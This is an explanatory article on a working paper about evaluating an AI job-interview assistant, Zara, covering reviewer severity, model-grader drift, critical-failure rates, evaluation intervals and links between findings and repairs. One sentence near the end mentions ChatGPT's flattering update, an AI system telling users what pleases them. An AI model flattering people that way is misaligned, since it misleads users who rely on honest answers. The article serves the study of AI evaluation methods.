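About 73% of the critical failures were faults in matching the sound to the picture. None of the nine aspects covers whether Zara asked an unlawful question or revealed another applicant's details, so the study provides little evidence about how well an assistant follows safety rules. The sample is also too small to detect rare violations reliably. If Zara broke such a rule in one interview in 10,000, it would do so three to nine times a week, but 2,611 recordings would have only a 23% chance of including an example. The paper is more useful for its methods, since a safety team also has to work out whether a score changed because of the assistant or because of the people scoring it.

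### A stricter reviewer hid the improvement

Reviewer A scored part of every batch and worked alone until May 21, when reviewer B joined and took on roughly half the recordings. On the same batches, B's index scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between recordings. A recording's batch explains only 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raises that to 16.2%.

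The average score of a batch is

*ȳ* = *θ* + Σ *s*ᵣ*γ*ᵣ + noise,

where *θ* is the assistant's true reliability, *s*ᵣ is the share of the batch that reviewer *r* scored and *γ*ᵣ is that reviewer's *severity*, the amount by which his or her scores differ from a reference reviewer's. With A as the reference, B's severity is −0.79. B scored 43% of the August 10 batch, which lowered its average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. Between May 9 and August 10 the raw average rose by only 0.13, while the adjusted one rose by 0.48.

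To estimate severity, Zhang and Esposito compared the two reviewers' scores within each batch, when both were watching the same assistant. They then converted every batch to reviewer A's scale and smoothed out some of the noise. On that scale, Zara's index rose by 0.53 standard deviations from late March to August 10. A's scores alone show a similar trend, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment.

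One correction per reviewer would not have been enough, because B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and B flagged critical failures less often. The reviewers mostly disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed on events such as a frozen picture. The pharmacy will therefore probably find it easier to compare scores over time for "Did the answer exceed the label dose?" than for "Was the answer responsible?"

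The method assumes that the gap between the reviewers stays the same. In the nine batches that both scored, the gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90, which is more variation than chance would explain, though B was always stricter. A bigger weakness is that the method can't detect both reviewers becoming more lenient together, which would look like an improvement in Zara. Having them rescore a few old recordings each month would test for that.

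### A new grader version is a new reviewer

Zhang and Esposito recommend treating each version of a model grader as a separate reviewer, and Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) provides good evidence for this. In that study, 12 models marked 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average marks differed by up to 219 points, although their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that chose its grader by correlation would not notice the difference. All five changes of model version that Sunkavalli tested also shifted the average mark, one of them by 133 points. A shift that large could cause a release gate with a fixed threshold to reject good versions or pass bad ones.

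A grader's severity matters for safety rules too. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine language models with human raters of hate speech. The models ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the people did, but applied a much higher threshold for calling a comment dehumanising or violent. A policy scanner with a similarly high threshold would let through comments that people would flag. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, recommend estimating each grader's severity along with each test's difficulty, so that a model can't rise in a ranking just because its grader was lenient.

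A fixed set of answers can show whether the grader has changed. In Sunkavalli's data, having the old and new versions mark the same 20 essays would usually reveal four of the five changes, while the smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100 essays. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a continuous version of this check, in which the current grader keeps re-marking answers that people have already marked. Those answers never change, so any lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. The method recognised an unannounced change of grader model in all 60 test runs and never attributed it to the assistant. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new answer, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

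### Critical failures rose before they fell

Zara's estimated rate of critical failures was 2.8% in late March, peaked at 6.3% around May 9, and fell to 2.5% by August 10. The rate ended almost where it began, even though the index had improved. The firm reported a rate of zero in its summary, based on an unfinished final batch of 35 recordings. If the true rate were 2.5%, a batch of that size would contain no critical failures 41% of the time.

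The rise followed a release on April 12. In the two batches after it, conversation structure was better than in the two before, but the critical failure rate was 4.7 percentage points higher. The release may have fixed some faults and introduced a worse one. Another possible cause is a bug in the recording system. When an applicant reconnected during an interview, a second recording could overwrite the first, so some of the "failures" may have been damaged recordings of interviews that went well. The log doesn't show when the bug began.

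Conversation structure improved most clearly. The share of interviews that lost at least one checklist item for it fell from 63% to 23%. Latency and the match between sound and picture also seem to have improved, but the evidence is weaker after correcting for nine separate tests.

Support tickets give a second measure that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From May to mid-September, the number of interview-related tickets stayed roughly flat, while the number of interviews and the number of tickets about technical issues both grew. Interview-related tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month, and the ratio of interview-related to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month. This fits the reviewers' scores, but only some people who have a bad interview complain. The mix of applicants also changed, with referrals supplying 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April and 44% for those posted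 in August.

### How long a score stays useful

The largest single jump in Zara's index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between May 21 and June 1, about seven weeks after the last release. Engineers may have changed something outside the production code, the vendor may have silently updated the model, or different people may have been applying. (The drift statistic for test suites would exclude the last explanation, because it compares versions on the same requests.)

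To estimate how quickly a score goes out of date, Zhang and Esposito treat reliability as something that wanders at random between evaluations. If *P* is the uncertainty (a variance) just after the last batch and *q* is the amount that each week adds, the uncertainty after *s* weeks is *P* + *qs*. It becomes as large as a change of size *D* when

*s* = (*D*² − *P*) / *q*.

For Zara, *P* is about 0.003 and *q* about 0.0074. The change after the April release was 0.20, the largest after any release. (0.20² − 0.003)/0.0074 is about five, so after about five weeks without an evaluation, micro1 could no longer tell whether Zara had changed by as much as it did in April.

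The five-week figure is very rough because 14 batches are too few to estimate *q* precisely. The 95% interval for *q* gives a useful life of 1 to 21 weeks. The figure also depends heavily on one unexplained jump in late May, without which there is no clear evidence that the index moved between releases at all. Since Zara didn't change steadily, a score could stay accurate for months and then become wrong overnight.

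Scores can go out of date even when the assistant stays the same. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested unchanged models on questions from different periods. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, the error in predicting a model's score for the next month more than doubled when the earlier score was 12 months old instead of one. Using only the most recent month's score cut the error by 45% compared with averaging all past scores. New medicines could also make the pharmacy's scores out of date, so last month's result should count for more than last year's.

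### Choosing how often to evaluate

Zhang and Esposito also derive a formula for the best interval between evaluations. Suppose a batch costs *c* and the team runs one every *h* weeks, so evaluation costs *c*/*h* a week. Uncertainty is close to zero after each batch and grows to *qh* just before the next, for an average of *qh*/2. If each unit of uncertainty costs the company κ a week in poor decisions, the total weekly cost is

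*c*/*h* + κ*qh*/2.

Waiting longer saves money on reviewers but leaves the team relying on older scores. The total is lowest when the saving from waiting slightly longer, *c*/*h*², equals the extra cost of uncertainty, κ*q*/2. Solving for *h* gives

*h*\* = √(2*c*/(κ*q*)).

With a batch cost of $2,000 and κ*q* of $1,000 per week squared, the best interval is √4, or two weeks.

| Interval | Weekly cost of batches | Weekly cost of uncertainty | Total |
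|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 2 weeks | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 weeks | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

Because of the square root, an assistant that drifts four times as fast needs evaluation only twice as often. The paper doesn't calculate an interval for Zara because nobody has measured κ. But micro1 paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $3,600 every two weeks, and at that price a two-week interval would be best if κ*q* were about $1,800.

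*Most Agentic AI Never Makes It Past the Demo* (Esposito, 2026), published seven months before the working paper, called for "continuous monitoring, not periodic audits". The formula supports that only if drift is very fast or a batch costs almost nothing, as is often the case with automated tests. The pharmacy's 800 runs cost $24, so with κ*q* still at $1,000 the best interval would be about a day and a half, close to its current nightly schedule.

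The formula assumes that drift is steady, that each batch removes nearly all the uncertainty, and that engineers can promptly fix whatever the reviewers find. The last assumption seems furthest from what happened at micro1.

### From a finding to a repair

Half of a typical batch had signed-off scores about seven days after the interviews, and the last scores took several weeks. If a fault began just after one batch, the next batch might be two weeks away, and half of its scores might not be signed off for another week.

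It then had to wait for a release. Only three releases changed Zara's behaviour in production during those five months, on April 12, July 16 and July 29. The first two were 95 days apart, so faults found in late April and early July could both have had to wait until July 16. Faster scoring would not have corrected the April fault any sooner unless it led micro1 to release a fix earlier. The firm may have had too few engineers to release more often, or it may have preferred to group changes together.

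The release dates don't fully explain the changes in the critical failure rate. Zhang and Esposito attribute the spring rise to a known problem that had not yet been repaired, but the rate began to fall in May, two months before the next release. Either a repair reached applicants without appearing in the log, or the rate fell for another reason.

The records also don't show which findings micro1 acted on, and none of the logged code changes cites one. If findings prompted the changes, more changes than usual should have come soon after reviewers signed off a batch. Of the 27 groups of changes, 63% came within a week of a sign-off date, compared with 67% expected by chance. This test is weak, though, because it detected the link only 37% of the time in a simulation where every change responded to a finding within three weeks. The aspects that improved were ones that engineers had worked on,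 which is some circumstantial evidence that findings and repairs were connected.

The most suggestive episode came before release, when reviewers also scored 910 recordings from test versions of Zara. On one test channel, their average impression fell from 8.5 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June. During June, engineers were trying new ways to reconnect dropped calls, and on June 23 they withdrew one of these changes. The fault never reached production. Nobody recorded whether the reviewers' scores or the engineers' own tests prompted the withdrawal. The decline had also begun three weeks before the first of the June changes. The nine checklist scores barely changed, so the only warning came from the reviewers' overall impression, much as it had come from staff unease before ChatGPT's flattering update.

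### When a finding is worth nothing

Zhang and Esposito argue that an evaluation has value only if it can change what the company repairs. If engineers will make the same changes on the same dates whatever the scores are, users get the same assistant with or without reviewers, and the company gains nothing from paying for the scores.

Adding engineers doesn't always make a finding more valuable. In the paper's example, exactly one of two parts is faulty, each equally likely to be the faulty one. The fault costs 10 if nobody repairs it, and each repair costs 1.

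| Repairs the team can make | Expected gain without evaluation | Gain with evaluation | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Without an evaluation, a team that can make only one repair has to guess which part to fix. It removes the fault half the time, so its expected gain is 5 − 1 = 4. A team that can make two repairs can fix both parts, so an evaluation only saves it the unnecessary repair. Evaluation is therefore most valuable to a team that can fix some of its faults but not all.

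In the model, a repair is a change to the assistant, but a company can also mitigate a failure, for example by offering another interview to an applicant whose call failed. If the next release is months away, mitigation may be the only way faster detection can help users.

### Why the improvement doesn't show that evaluation worked

micro1 evaluated Zara throughout the period in which it improved, so there is no unevaluated version to compare it with. Engineers might have made the same repairs in response to complaints or their own tests. Changes in the applicants or the vendor's model could also have raised the scores. The support tickets make it more likely that interviews really improved, but they don't show why.

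Zhang and Esposito suggest addressing this by varying the amount of evaluation over time and recording which finding prompted each code change. A company would have to plan both before the programme began. Evaluating only some groups of applicants would not solve the problem, because a repair to Zara affects every group at once.

Even randomised tests of new versions don't show whether an evaluation programme helps, because they compare versions of the assistant rather than teams with and without a programme. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes A/B tests of customer service assistants at the bank Nubank. For questions about card deliveries, the assistant's customer satisfaction score rose by 37 percentage points over the first version, and the share of customers who solved their problem without a human rose by 29 points.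 Some of the gain probably came from new abilities, such as ordering a replacement card.

Gupta and colleagues also say that better evaluation lets a team improve its assistant faster. Their engineers can trace a failed test to one part of the prompt, change that part and test again without waiting for customer data. That should save time, but the paper doesn't compare their speed with that of a team with worse evaluations.

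A company still has to decide whether to pay for reviewers. In September, micro1 received 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have if their ratio to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the savings cover the reviewers' pay as long as the programme caused at least 18% of that reduction. At $25 a ticket, the minimum rises to 73%. Neither percentage includes the engineers' time, and both depend on the baseline month. With June as the baseline, the reduction would be about 1,900 tickets.
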